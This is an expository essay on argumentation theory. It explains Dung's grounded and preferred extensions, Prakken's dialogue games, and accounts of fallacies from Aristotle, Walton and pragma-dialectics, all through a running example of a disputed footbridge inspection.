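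Here are three arguments about the footbridge:

- A: The bridge is safe, because Ruiz says so.
- B: Ruiz's word is no guide to the whole bridge, because Ruiz did not examine the foundations.
- C: That gap does not matter, because Ruiz had read a diver's report on the foundations before calling the bridge safe.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and nothing attacks C.

Dung calls an argument acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker. So A is acceptable with respect to the set {C}, because C attacks B. Let F(S) stand for all the arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. With a finite number of arguments, we can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

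1. F(∅) = {C}, because only C has no attackers.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks the only argument that attacks A.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the grounded extension is {A, C}.

Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, calls an argument justified if it is in the grounded extension, overruled if a justified argument attacks it, and defensible otherwise. Here A and C are justified and B is overruled.

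A simpler rule would be to accept an argument whenever we reject everything that attacks it. That works for these three arguments but not when two arguments attack each other. Suppose Ben adds argument D, that the bridge is unsafe because an angler saw one of the piers leaning. A and D have opposite conclusions, so each attacks the other. The simpler rule would let us accept either one and reject the other, but it wouldn't determine which. The calculation of the grounded extension now stops at {C}. Only A attacks D, and because we start from the empty set, we can't add an argument that depends on itself for its defence. So A and D are both defensible, and the question of safety stays open.

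Dung also defines a bolder standard, the preferred extension. This is a set of arguments, as large as possible, that do not attack each other and that together attack everything attacking any of them. With all four arguments there are two such sets, {A, C} and {C, D}. Prakken thinks the right standard depends on the purpose. A judge deciding guilt should not pick one of two evenly matched stories, but software with two conflicting goals may sensibly choose one to pursue.

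The cautious standard can miss conclusions that everyone would accept. In Prakken's example, Brigt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests he is Norwegian. Both the Dutch and Norwegians like ice skating, so it seems reasonable to conclude that he does too. But the grounded extension contains no argument for this conclusion, because each of the two arguments for it depends on a disputed nationality.

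A defensible argument can also block others. Suppose someone argues that children should walk to school over the footbridge because it is the shortest route, and the angler's argument D attacks this. D is not justified, but no justified argument attacks it either, so the argument for the footbridge is not justified. Prakken calls arguments like D "zombie arguments" because they are neither alive nor fully dead. Ben can therefore block a conclusion without winning the argument he uses against it.

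### Where the attacks come from

Dung's framework takes the attacks as given, so we need another way to determine them. B is an undercutter. It attacks A, but A does not attack B, since A implies nothing about what Ruiz examined. D is a rebuttal, and rebuttals between arguments of equal strength go both ways. Ben could also attack a premise, for example by arguing that Ruiz never called the bridge safe. An attack on an intermediate step in an argument counts as an attack on everything that depends on that step.

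Rebuttals and undercutters work only against presumptive arguments. If Ana's argument were deductively valid, Ben could attack only its premises.

An attack can also fail because it is too weak. Prakken therefore separates attack from defeat. One argument defeats another if it attacks the other and is not the weaker of the two. Suppose the council considers Ruiz's inspection much better evidence than the angler's remark. Then A defeats D but D does not defeat A. Redoing the calculation with defeats instead of attacks gives {C} at the first step and {A, C} at the second, so A is justified again.

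This brings back a judgement of strength, but only of relative strength, and the parties can argue about that too. In one of Prakken's examples, two people disagree about whether a newspaper may report a cabinet minister's illness. One appeals to the principle that newspapers should not publish private information without consent, and the other to the principle that they may publish anything of public significance. The first then argues that privacy takes priority in this case, because the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work. If that argument stands, it breaks the tie. If nobody offers such an argument, the council has to make the comparison or the tie remains.

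### Attacking and surrendering replies

Dung's frameworks contain only complete arguments, not the other moves of a dialogue game, such as asking why, conceding and retracting. In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Prakken (2005) designed a family of games that include these moves and in which players can tell who is ahead after every move. He wanted a running result because otherwise a stubborn player could avoid losing by refusing to concede until the opponent got tired and agreed to stop.

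These are the games mentioned earlier, in which every move after the first must reply to a previous one, though not necessarily the latest. Each reply either attacks a move by the other player or surrenders to it.

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim p | Why p | Concede p |
| Why p | An argument for p | Retract p |
| An argument | Why, for one of its premises; a counter-argument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
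| Concede or retract | None | None |

A move is "in" if the other player has surrendered to it, or if all the attacking replies to it are "out". Otherwise it is "out". A move without replies is therefore in. The proponent is ahead while the opening claim is in, and otherwise the opponent is. A player can concede a premise without surrendering to the whole argument, so Ben can grant that Ruiz calls the bridge safe and still attack the step from that premise to Ana's conclusion.

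Here is the footbridge exchange under these rules:

| Move | Replies to | Status of the moves afterwards | Who is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ana claims that the bridge is safe | – | 1 in | Ana |
| 2. Ben asks why | 1 | 2 in, 1 out | Ben |
| 3. Ana argues that it is safe since Ruiz says so | 2 | 3 in, 2 out, 1 in | Ana |
| 4. Ben argues that Ruiz's word is no guide to the whole bridge, since Ruiz did not examine the foundations | 3 | 4 in, 3 out, 2 in, 1 out | Ben |
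| 5. Ana argues that this gap does not matter, since Ruiz had read a second report, by a diver, that covers the foundations | 4 | 5 in, 4 out, 3 in, 2 out, 1 in | Ana |

We work out each row by starting with the newest move and going backwards. After move 4, nobody has replied to Ben's undercutter, so it is in. That puts Ana's argument, move 3, out. Ben's "why?", move 2, then has no successful answer, so it is in again and Ana's claim is out. Move 5 reverses all of this. Prakken proves that every finite dialogue has exactly one assignment of "in" and "out", so two people who apply the rule correctly to the same transcript will agree on who is ahead.

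Move 5 answers Ben's undercutter only because Ruiz had read the diver's report. Otherwise, Ruiz's testimony would still be based only on what Ruiz learned on the deck.

### Which moves are relevant

Suppose there was no diver's report. Ana can go back to move 2 and give a different reason: a second engineer has examined every part of the bridge and calls it safe. Her first argument is still out, but Ben's "why?" now has a successful answer, so her claim is in. Ben then attacks move 3 with the invoice showing that the builder pays Ruiz. This changes nothing, because move 3 is already out and Ana no longer needs it.

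Prakken calls an attacking move relevant if it changes the status of the opening claim. A surrendering move is relevant if an attack on the same target would have changed that status. Ben's invoice is therefore irrelevant, and he has to attack the argument about the second engineer instead. If he succeeds, and Ana goes back to defending Ruiz by answering move 4, the invoice becomes relevant.

In the strict version of the game, only relevant moves are legal, and the turn passes as soon as the speaker is ahead. A turn therefore consists of any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack. This keeps the exchange short, but it prevents Ben from raising the foundations and the invoice in the same turn, because Ana's claim is out after his first attack. Prakken offers a looser version for settings such as parliamentary debate, where speakers can't reply to each other immediately. In this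 version, a player who is already ahead can also make attacks that add another way of winning, so Ana would have to answer both of Ben's points to retake the lead.

Prakken's definition of relevance covers only a move's place in the exchange, not its content. He gives the example of someone who argues that you owe them 50,000 dollars because the earth is round. A court would call this argument irrelevant, but it could well be relevant under his definition. The rules can't exclude it without the underlying logic or critical questions.

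### When the game agrees with the logic

The game would be of little use if Ana could be winning when the statements made so far did not support her claim. Researchers have therefore tried to prove that the result of a game matches the grounded extension.

The simplest result is for a game in which players can only put forward arguments, all taken from a fixed set. The proponent starts with an argument for the claim. The opponent must always reply with a counter-argument at least as strong as its target, and the proponent must reply with one that is stronger than its target and that they have not used before. Prakken reports that the proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a plan that succeeds whatever the opponent does, if and only if the starting argument is in the grounded extension. Winning a single game does not show that the proponent has such a strategy, because the opponent may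 have overlooked a good reply.

In a real exchange the set of arguments isn't fixed, since each player keeps adding premises. Prakken's main theorem in the 2005 paper covers this case. It considers only premises that the players have defended, which excludes those with an unanswered "why?" and those that a player has retracted after a challenge. The theorem states that the proponent is ahead if and only if the exchange contains an argument for the opening claim that is justified, in the sense of the grounded extension, on the basis of the defended premises. It holds under three conditions:

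- The dialogue is finite. In an endless chain of attacks, the odd-numbered moves could all be in and the even-numbered ones out, or the reverse.
- Nobody has surrendered. A player can concede a point without having to, and so give away a game that the arguments would have won.
- The dialogue is "logically completed", meaning that the players have put forward every counter-argument they could build from the premises on the table.

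The last condition is very demanding. Suppose Ana mentions in move 3 that Ruiz signed the statement on 3 March, and in move 5 that the diver's report is dated 10 March. Together, her premises show that Ruiz could not have read the report before signing. If Ben doesn't notice, Ana stays ahead even though the record no longer supports her claim, because the game counts only the arguments that players make. Prakken accepts that the condition is strong, and adds that "nothing prevents a player from losing a dialogue by mistake".

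He also considers what would happen if the players stopped early and then continued with only arguments built from defended premises. If the proponent has a winning strategy in that continuation, those premises justify the claim. The converse, that the proponent has a winning strategy if those premises justify the claim, needs more assumptions, mainly that the set of defended premises stays the same. That set can change, because an argument that was unusable for lack of support can become usable when a player supplies the support.

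Some rules can stop a player from making a good reply. If each move may receive only one reply, Ben could realise after move 5 that he had a better answer to move 3 and be unable to give it, even if the premises for it came up only in move 5. Prakken's games let players go back to earlier moves for this reason. A rule that players must keep their commitments consistent can also block a good reply. In one of Prakken's examples, the proponent's only good reply contradicts a premise that he used earlier and has since abandoned. He can't retract the old premise, because the retraction would be irrelevant, so he can't make the reply and loses a claim that the premises support. The main theorem still holds under the consistency rule, but the results about continuing an unfinished dialogue do not.

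Later work has proved similar results for other standards and types of dialogue. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014), two programs build a shared framework by stating rules, assumptions and what would contradict each assumption. The paper proves, for the grounded extension and two other standards, that if a dialogue succeeds under its dialogue rules, the dialogue's claim is acceptable in the framework the programs have built. The programs need not be truthful and may make up rules they do not hold, so the result shows only that the claim is acceptable given what they have disclosed, which may be false.

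### Claims that lose although they are true

All these theorems compare the result with the premises the parties have put forward. Ana and Ben may know relevant things that neither mentions, and there are facts about the bridge that neither knows.

Prakken defines stricter tests that take the parties' knowledge into account. By these tests, rules are sound if the parties accept a claim only when their combined knowledge justifies it. Rules are strongly complete if, whenever that knowledge justifies the claim, every legal dialogue ends with the claim accepted. His game guarantees neither, because its rules ignore what the players believe. Even games that restrict players to what they believe can fail, as in the earlier case where Ben, as a program, had to concede Ana's claim despite having a good answer to her argument. Parsons and McBurney proved that, under one set of rules, if both parties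 end up committed to a claim, their combined beliefs support it. But the proof relies on strong assumptions about what the players believe and how they reason, which the council can't check for Ana and Ben.

So Ana can lose when she is right. Suppose Ruiz had read the diver's report, but Ana has never heard of it. After move 4 she has no reply, and Ben is ahead in the game. The same happens if she has heard of the report but needs a day to find it and the meeting ends in ten minutes. Ben can also lose when he is right, if he never learns that Ruiz skipped the foundations.

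The winner can depend on when the exchange is scheduled to stop. In every row of the footbridge table, the player who has just moved is ahead. Under the strict rules this is always true after an attack, because an attack is legal only if it puts the speaker ahead. Ben wins if the council stops the exchange after move 4, but Ana wins if it stops after move 5. Prakken expects real exchanges to end by agreement or by an outside decision, rather than because a player has run out of moves.

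A player who only asks questions also has an advantage. After move 5, Ben can ask why he should believe that Ruiz had read the diver's report. This challenge puts him ahead at once, and he needs no evidence to make it. Ana has to answer with a new premise, which he can also challenge. Prakken suggests adding a third party who can reverse the burden of proof after a challenge, so that Ben would have to argue that Ruiz had not read the report. This third party would need to judge which challenges deserve an answer, and the in/out calculation was meant to avoid such judgements.

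The council can still use the calculation if it treats the result as provisional. After move 4, Ana's claim is out only because nobody has answered the point about the foundations. The council can see from the transcript that it should investigate this point, and it can ring Ruiz before deciding whether to keep the bridge closed.

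## Telling a fair test from a tactic

If the council rings Ruiz, Ben will have to question an engineer without knowing any engineering. Aristotle thought a layman could do this well. He also thought similar questioning could make a real expert look ignorant, and he tried to explain how the two kinds of questioning differ.

### Aristotle on testing an expert

Aristotle contrasts examination arguments with contentious ones in a passage that Krabbe and van Laar quote from the *Sophistical Refutations*. On their reading, an examination argument starts from statements that the answerer accepts and thinks any expert in the field must know. A contentious argument starts from opinions that only seem to be generally accepted, or it only seems to reach its conclusion.

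Suppose Ben asks whether an engineer has to look at the foundations before calling a whole bridge safe, and Ruiz says yes. Ben then asks whether Ruiz looked at them, and Ruiz says no. Ruiz's answers imply that the report claimed too much. Ben is testing Ruiz rather than the bridge, so he doesn't need to know whether the first answer was right.

Now suppose Ben asks whether a safe thing can ever hurt anyone, and Ruiz says no. Ben asks whether anyone has slipped on the deck in a frost, and Ruiz says yes. Ben concludes that the bridge is not safe. His argument is contentious because "safe" meant that the bridge would not fall down in Ruiz's report, but free of every danger in Ben's first question.

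Aristotle objects that such arguments do not expose ignorance, since people also use them to trap those who know the subject. The frost question would catch the best engineer in the country as easily as a fraud, so the council learns nothing about Ruiz if Ruiz fails it. A good engineer could answer the question about the foundations, because a good engineer would have looked at them.

Aristotle also requires the argument to belong to the subject. His example is someone who argues that a walk after dinner isn't good for you because Zeno proved motion impossible. That isn't a medical argument, since it would count equally against any advice to move. Ben would do the same if he told Ruiz that nobody can know the future, so nobody can know that the bridge will stand.

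The answerer can spoil a discussion too. Aristotle calls an answerer peevish if they refuse to grant a general statement, however many examples they are given, and offer no objection or counter-argument. Suppose Ruiz agrees that ten bridges fell because of their foundations but will not admit that foundations matter to safety, and gives no reason. Aristotle says it is sometimes necessary in such a case to attack the speaker rather than the thesis. Krabbe and van Laar take this to allow personal attacks that would normally be out of place, so whether an attack is fair can depend on what the other party has already done.

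Aristotle separates the two kinds of argument partly by their quality and partly by the arguer's aim. The contentious arguer wants only to appear to have won, and the sophist wants to appear wise and make money from it. But an argument's quality doesn't always match the arguer's aim. Ben's question about the foundations would still be a good one if he asked it only to embarrass Ana. Similarly, "Who pays you?" is the same question whether Ben asks it to find out how far to trust Ruiz or to make the council stop listening.

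### Three accounts of an unfair move

Walton defines a fallacy as a bad argument that looks correct and obstructs the dialogue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls an argument a paralogism if it fails a requirement of its scheme, and a sophism if it is a tactic for unfairly getting the better of the other party. Ana commits a paralogism if she cites Ruiz on foundations when Ruiz is an expert only on decks.

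A sophism may extend over several moves, so it can begin with a good argument. Suppose Ana cites Ruiz correctly, but when Ben asks what Ruiz examined, she replies that people without training have no business questioning engineers. She treats a presumption as proof by blocking his question.

Walton and Krabbe look instead at changes in the type of dialogue. Some changes are harmless interruptions. As Krabbe and van Laar reconstruct the theory, any other change is licit if and only if the new dialogue helps achieve the goals of the old one, the speaker has made the change clear, and the other party agrees to it, at least tacitly.

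*Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) gives a case that meets these conditions. A contractor and the owner of a new house are negotiating how deep the foundations should be. The contractor wants them shallow and argues that it is the owner's turn to give way, since the contractor gave way over the roof. The owner suggests finding out what the official standards require and how deep the neighbours' foundations are. With this information, they can return to the negotiation and settle it sensibly.

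If Ben is losing the argument about safety and tells Ana that she has always been gullible, he makes an illicit shift to a quarrel. A quarrel doesn't help them find out whether the bridge is safe, and Ana hasn't agreed to have one. Ben can't defend the remark by saying that insults are normal in quarrels, because Walton judges such a move by the standards of the dialogue that the parties originally set out to have.

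Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, the founders of pragma-dialectics, instead judge every move by the rules for a critical discussion. There are ten, and any breach is a fallacy, even if the speaker has not given an argument at all. The cases below need seven of them:

| Rule | A breach in the footbridge dispute |
| --- | --- |
| Neither party may stop the other from stating a view or doubting one | Ana threatens to have Ben sacked if he keeps asking |
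| A party who states a view must defend it on request | Ben says that Ruiz is corrupt and refuses to say why |
| An attack must address the view that the other party stated | Ben refutes the claim that no footbridge ever collapses, which Ana never made |
| Arguments must be relevant to the view at issue | Ana argues that the bridge is safe because the school needs it |
| The parties must apply argumentation schemes correctly | Ana cites a dentist on foundations |
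| Wording must be clear and unambiguous | Ben uses "safe" in two senses |
| A party whose defence fails must give up the view, and a party who gets a successful answer must give up the doubt | Ben repeats an objection that Ana has already met |

The rules seem to assume that people argue only to settle a question reasonably, but most people also want to win. The theory later added the idea of strategic manoeuvring, which *The Contextuality of Fallacies* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2007) describes as the attempt to pursue both aims at once. Arguers manoeuvre by choosing which points to raise, adapting them to the audience and deciding how to present them. Ana might open with the second engineer's report because the council respects that engineer, which would be fair. Manoeuvring derails when an arguer's wish to persuade overrides their commitment to a critical exchange and they break a rule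 as a result.

The council still has to find the broken rule, so the idea of derailment doesn't give it a new test. But the idea helps explain why people miss fallacies. Each fallacy has a legitimate counterpart that looks much the same, and listeners usually assume that a speaker is being reasonable.

### The dispute over dialectical shifts

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser agree with Walton that context affects whether a move is fallacious, but they think his dialogue types confuse how people argue with how they should argue. Walton and Krabbe say that the types are standards, not accounts of how people behave. Yet they also describe everyday discussions as mixtures of these standards, and Walton uses field research to support the idea that discussions shift between types. In that research, students could tell when a classroom discussion had turned into a personal chat. Such research can show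 what people do and notice, but not what they ought to do. Walton and Krabbe even remark that an outrageous fallacy may be the most successful technique in an eristic discussion, which is a fair observation about quarrelsome people but odd as part of a standard for how to argue.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also doubt that the idea of a shift adds anything. If Ana threatens Ben while they are discussing the foundations, we can simply say that threats are out of place in that discussion. Talk of shifts may even let her excuse the threat by claiming that she was proposing a negotiation. The requirement that both parties agree to a shift ought to rule out this excuse, but van Eemeren and Houtlosser point to Walton's own example of two people on a bicycle ride, in which one seems to make a legitimate shift without the other's agreement.

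They propose general norms whose criteria vary between settings. For example, an appeal to authority must always be sound, but the criteria for soundness differ between a law case, where someone may cite a legal code, and a political debate.

Krabbe and van Laar discuss the same problem in the same issue of *Informal Logic*. They are responding to an earlier paper by van Eemeren and Houtlosser, and accept its distinction between conventional activities and ideal models. They would treat the six dialogue types as activities that people can recognise, and develop a separate ideal model for each. The evaluator then chooses a model to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and need not always follow Walton's requirement to go back to the start of the conversation.

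This removes the confusion, but it makes the verdicts relative. The same change from bargaining to persuasion could be unfair by the standards of negotiation and proper by those of persuasion. The council has a reason to choose one model over another because it wants to know whether the bridge will hold. Someone whom Ana and Ben had simply asked to say which of them was being unfair would find that choice harder. Krabbe and van Laar also acknowledge that only persuasion dialogue has a well-specified model so far.

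Walton was still using dialectical shifts to analyse arguments in 2009. In *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, he discusses an example from a textbook by Rescher. The speaker claims that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican War because questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the country's enemies. Walton points out that these reasons support a different conclusion, that people should not question the war in public. He adds that the speaker has shifted from a discussion about history to a deliberation about what is prudent to say.

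The mismatch between reasons and conclusion is enough reason to reject the argument. Walton uses the shift to explain why anyone would fall for it. This is useful, but in doing so he concedes much of what van Eemeren and Houtlosser had said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later turned to other ways of explaining fallacies. An apparent shift in a conversation's purpose is probably best treated as a warning sign, and a reason to check which conclusion the new arguments support.

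### Asking who pays Ruiz

A lawyer cross-examining Ruiz in court asks who paid for the inspection. All three accounts allow this, because the question belongs to the expert opinion scheme, testing witnesses is part of a trial, and no rule for critical discussion forbids it. Ruiz is there to answer and can mention having twice condemned bridges by the same builder. The question is fair even though the lawyer presumably wants to win. It would be unfair to cut Ruiz off before the answer, or to tell the jury that the payment proves the bridge unsafe.

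The question is easier to misuse in a public dispute. Suppose Ben writes to the local newspaper, "Ask yourselves who pays Ruiz." Readers will take this as an accusation, but Ben has not openly stated anything he can be made to defend, and Ruiz may not even see the letter. If Ben denies having accused anyone, he is evading his duty to defend a view. If his next five letters are all about Ruiz, he has stopped discussing the bridge and started a quarrel. A letter that described the builder's invoice and asked for a second inspection would be fair, because Ruiz could dispute the invoice and the council could act on the request.

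Walton and Macagno give a similar case about acid rain. Wilma argues that reports of the problem are exaggerated and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company and says people should not take her argument at face value. Walton and Macagno present this as bias, in which one party defends her own side while the other is trying to resolve a disagreement. On that reading, Wilma made the illicit shift and Bob exposes it with his personal remark. His conclusion is also suitably modest, since he asks people to check her argument rather than reject it.

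In a joint inquiry, Ruiz and two surveyors are trying to find out whether the foundations have moved. If they all read the same instruments, Ruiz's income has no bearing on the result, and mentioning it would only make the work harder. But if Ruiz alone took the measurements before the flood, and nobody can repeat them, the inquiry depends on Ruiz's word, and the surveyors have a good reason to ask about Ruiz's income.

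In all three settings, therefore, the question is relevant to the extent that the argument rests on Ruiz's word. The setting affects whether Ruiz can reply and how much proof the questioner needs. This fits van Eemeren and Houtlosser's view, that norms stay constant while criteria vary, better than the view that each type of dialogue has its own standard.

### Asking "why?" without end

Suppose Ben answers every reason that Ana gives with "why?" Each challenge is allowed, since she has to defend what she asserts. Most theories cover her duties in much more detail than his. Van Laar and Krabbe (2011) set out to correct this imbalance in *The burden of criticism*.

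In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism, because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks, "Are you sure?" Bruce responds by asking why she doubts the investigations. Van Laar and Krabbe think his reply is generally a good one, though it may look as though he is avoiding her question. He still has to defend his statement about the phosphorus, and he can do it better if he knows why she doubts it. Perhaps she thinks that he should have used another test, or that arsenic could replace phosphorus.

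They call a bare "why?" a pure challenge, as in "Why should I believe the foundations are sound?" In a bound challenge, the critic adds a consideration that would count against the statement, as in "Why should I believe the foundations are sound, given the flood in April?" The bound challenge is better criticism and more helpful to Ana, because it shows her what she has to answer.

The critic's duties depend on the status of the statement. A presumption, in van Laar and Krabbe's sense, is a starting point that the parties agreed on or that people in their setting normally accept. A critic can withdraw from it, but not for free:

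| What Ana asks after Ben's challenge | If the statement is not a presumption | If the statement is a presumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes you doubt it? | She may ask, and it is better if he answers, but he need not | She may ask, and he must answer |
| What is your argument that it is false? | She may ask only if he has denied the statement, and then he must answer | The same |
| What entitles you to question it? | She may not ask | She may ask, and he must answer |

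Suppose Ben asks why the council should believe that Ruiz's tape measure is accurate. Everybody relies on tape measures, so Ana can ask why he doubts this one. If he won't say, he commits what van Laar and Krabbe call the fallacy of thwarting, because he has removed a shared starting point without telling her what she could use instead.

So Ben can't question things that both sides take for granted as freely as he questions other statements. He need not explain his doubts about statements that were never common ground, although van Laar and Krabbe say that the discussion would be better if he did. The last rule in the earlier table requires him to give up a doubt once Ana has answered it, but under the same theory the participants decide whether she has, so a stubborn critic can always decide that she hasn't.

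Ben does nothing wrong under the shift account either, because he never leaves the persuasion dialogue. Walton's notion of a sophism works better because it covers several moves together, but it doesn't specify how many questions are too many. Ana's most useful reply may be to ask Ben what kind of argument would convince him, as van Laar and Krabbe suggest. If he says he wants to see a diver's report and then shows no interest when she produces it, the council has some evidence that his questions are a tactic, which no single "why?" could have provided.

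In a commentary on van Laar and Krabbe, Marcelo Dascal objects that the duty to help the other side can't apply to every debate, because giving an adversary strategic advice is self-defeating when the goal is victory. Dascal is right about how such debaters will behave. But the council, unlike Ben, doesn't care who wins. It can refuse to count a doubt that Ben won't explain, which makes explaining it his best way to win.

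### Quibbling over a word

Critics can fairly object to wording. Van Laar and Krabbe allow a critic to say which terms would be clear or acceptable, just as a critic may say which facts need checking. When Ana says that Ruiz "inspected the bridge", Ben should ask whether "inspected" covers the foundations, because the whole dispute depends on what that word means.

Suppose Ben objects instead that Ruiz cannot have "inspected" the deck, because Ruiz walked along it without kneeling down. Ana can test whether this is a quibble by accepting his definition. She withdraws the word and says that Ruiz walked the deck and tested every board with a hammer. If her argument is as strong as before, the objection was only about the word. If an inspector can't find rot without kneeling, Ben had a real point but expressed it badly.

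Quibbles can do serious harm. In 1985, at the Toronto trial of the Holocaust denier Ernst Zündel, a lawyer cross-examined Rudolf Vrba, who had escaped from Auschwitz in 1944 and helped to write an early report on the camp. *Quotations and Presumptions* (Walton and Macagno, 2011), a study of how arguers use people's earlier words against them, reproduces parts of the transcript. Vrba had said that a structure was six and a half to seven feet high. When he later referred to a quarrel over whether it was four feet or six, the lawyer asked, "Is it shrinking now?" Vrba told the court that he had not gone there with a tape measure. A witness can misjudge a height by a foot or two and still be right about what stood there and what people used it for.

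The lawyer also asked why Vrba's book put the capacity of the crematoria at 12,000 bodies a day when the 1944 report had put it at about 6,000. Taken alone, this was a fair question, because comparing a witness's statements is an ordinary way to test them and the gap was large. Vrba answered that the camp had added equipment after his escape. The lawyer then asked whether the book was fiction or history. Walton and Macagno see this cross-examination as a hasty generalisation from imprecise details to the conclusion that the witness was a liar.

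The critical-discussion rules can deal with some quibbles. Ben's trick with "safe" breaks the rule about clear wording, and an attack on a detail that Ana's case doesn't need is irrelevant. But the parties may disagree about whether a word is ambiguous. Van Laar's *Kritiek op dubbelzinnigheid* ("Criticism of ambiguity"), a paper in Dutch, proposes that they hold a separate critical discussion, with its own rules, about whether one of them has committed a fallacy of ambiguity. This is reasonable when both want an answer, but it would also suit a quibbler, because arguing about the meaning of "inspected" leaves less time to discuss the foundations.

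### Threats that carry information

Walton's scheme for an argument from threat has three premises: bad consequences will follow if you do something, the speaker is in a position to bring them about, and the speaker will do so. The last premise separates a threat from a warning. A doctor who says that drinking will kill you is giving a warning, because the doctor will not cause your death. Some people disguise threats as warnings. In one of Walton's examples, a man selling "protection" mentions that the last person who refused to buy it had an unfortunate accident.

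Suppose the builder writes to the council, "If you publicly call our bridge unsafe, we will sue you for damages." This is a threat, but the council also needs to know about it, because a careless statement could cost the town a lot of money if the builder has a good legal case.

Like the threat of eviction in the earlier example, the letter gives a reason to act but no evidence for a belief. The council can distinguish the two by imagining that its own lawyer had reported the legal risk. The risk would still matter in deciding what to publish, but it would still not be evidence about the state of the foundations.

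The three accounts identify different faults in the letter. On Walton's first account, the threat is a presumptive argument about what to do, and the council misuses the argument if it draws a conclusion about safety. On the shift account, the letter may be acceptable in a negotiation over repairs but not in a discussion of whether the bridge will hold. By the rules for critical discussion, the letter's main fault is that it discourages councillors from expressing their doubts. It can have this fault even if every sentence in it is true and nobody is confused about what follows from it.

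Walton's own example of jury intimidation supports the third diagnosis. A motorcycle gang threatens to kill a juror, who knows that the threat is not evidence but is afraid and asks to leave the jury. Nobody is fooled, so it is doubtful that the threat has the semblance of correctness that Walton's definition of a fallacy requires. He acknowledges this problem and suggests that the argument could still be called fallacious because it is irrelevant to the trial. It seems simpler to say that the gang has stopped a juror from judging the case.

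A few extra facts can also make a threat acceptable. Walton describes a professor who tells a student to stop arguing against free will or fail the course. The threat is outrageous if the student is just defending a position in a seminar. But if the student's argument depends on a mistake that the course has corrected, the professor may be telling the student, rather rudely, how the exam will be marked.

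### Whether motive matters

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walton in 1995 reserved the word "fallacy" for arguments meant to deceive, and called unintentional breaches blunders. This distinction fits everyday blame, since we think worse of Ana if she knows that Ruiz skipped the foundations than if she has misread the report.

It is much less helpful in judging the argument. Her evidence about the foundations is equally poor in both cases, and the council would need to know what she was thinking to choose the right label. People often can't report their own motives reliably. Ben may sincerely believe he is testing Ruiz when he is mostly enjoying himself. The encyclopedia describes work by Vasco Correia, who links particular biases to particular fallacies and notes that a bias can produce a fallacy without intent to deceive.

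Van Laar and Krabbe leave psychological motives aside. They say a critic should explain a doubt, which means naming the consideration that stands in the way of agreement. Ana has to deal with the flood whether Ben mentions it to protect his own position or to help her with hers.

Another reason to ignore motive when assessing a question is that the person asking it is not asking anyone to take their word for anything. If Ana dismissed Ben's question about the foundations because he only wants to humiliate her, she would be making an irrelevant personal attack. His motives would become relevant if he did ask people to take his word for something, for example by saying that he saw one of the piers move.

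Knowing people's motives can still help the council predict what they will do. If Ben has shown that he wants the bridge closed whatever the evidence, the council may limit his time or have someone else question Ruiz. Virtue theories of argument cover such dispositions. Andrew Aberdein, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, traces many fallacies to vices in arguers and audiences, such as too much deference to experts or too little respect for them. Such a vice may explain why Ben keeps making the same mistake, but the council still has to identify the mistake first.

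### One move or the whole pattern

There is a good case for judging each move by itself. The council can read the question in the transcript and see what it was about, without a theory of what Ben is trying to do. This also protects unpopular critics, since someone who has asked nine foolish questions may have a good tenth one. Most of Aristotle's thirteen fallacies suit this approach because they are faults in a single step of reasoning. Krabbe and van Laar count only three, including begging the question, that involve a longer stretch of argument.

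Endless questioning and many quibbles consist of moves that are each acceptable on their own. The lawyer could justify asking Vrba about the two figures, but it looks bad that a good answer had no effect on the accusation. Anyone who looked only at single questions would miss this.

But length is a poor guide to unfairness. An engineer preparing a safety report might ask Ruiz sixty questions, one for each part of the bridge, and all could be worth asking. Judging by the pattern also lets Ana use a new tactic, complaining about Ben's "constant questions" whenever one of them is awkward. The council should judge each question on its merits first, then use the pattern to decide how much more time to give the questioner.

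Several checks hold up across these cases, and the council can apply all of them without knowing what Ben wants:

1. Does the argument depend on what the critic is attacking? Ruiz's pay matters if the council is relying on Ruiz's word, and hardly matters if anyone can repeat the measurements. A disputed word matters if replacing it changes the strength of the argument.
2. Would a competent and honest person do better under this questioning than a fraud? If not, the result says nothing about Ruiz, however embarrassing it is.
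3. Can the other party reply? A threat, an interruption or an accusation in a newspaper that Ruiz never sees can all prevent an answer.
4. What happens after a good answer? A fair critic drops the point, or explains what is still missing. Someone who is only trying to win can move on to the next accusation as though nobody had answered the last.

The fourth check works best if the council asks Ben in advance what would settle his doubt and writes down his answer. If he asks for a diver's report and Ana brings one, he may still have a good reason to object, such as a pier the diver missed, but he will have to say which pier.

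## What a player can do to win without breaking a rule

The council's four checks all apply to what Ana or Ben has said. If Ana knows something that would defeat her case and nobody asks about it, she can keep quiet, because none of the games described so far requires a player to volunteer a damaging fact.

The protocol lets a player choose among the legal moves, and that choice, the player's strategy, can decide who wins. Hunter (2014), in *Analysis of Dialogical Argumentation via Finite State Machines*, gives a small example. A player may argue for either of two claims but not both, and the opponent has a counter-argument only to the first. Both openings are legal, but only the second wins. Hunter finds the winning opening by mapping every course the dialogue can take and working back from the endings, assuming the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the player. This method,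 called minimax, requires knowing what the opponent could say, and Ana doesn't know that about Ben.

### True arguments that hurt the person who has them

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, describe a chain of four arguments in which one party wins by hiding a good argument. It fits the footbridge well. The first three arguments below are familiar, except that a councillor now puts forward the third:

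- A (Ana): The bridge is safe, because Ruiz says so.
- B (Ben): Ruiz's word is no guide to the whole bridge, because Ruiz did not examine the foundations.
- C (the councillor): That gap does not matter, because Ruiz had read a diver's report on the foundations.
- E (Ana): Ruiz cannot have read the diver's report, because it is dated a week after Ruiz signed.

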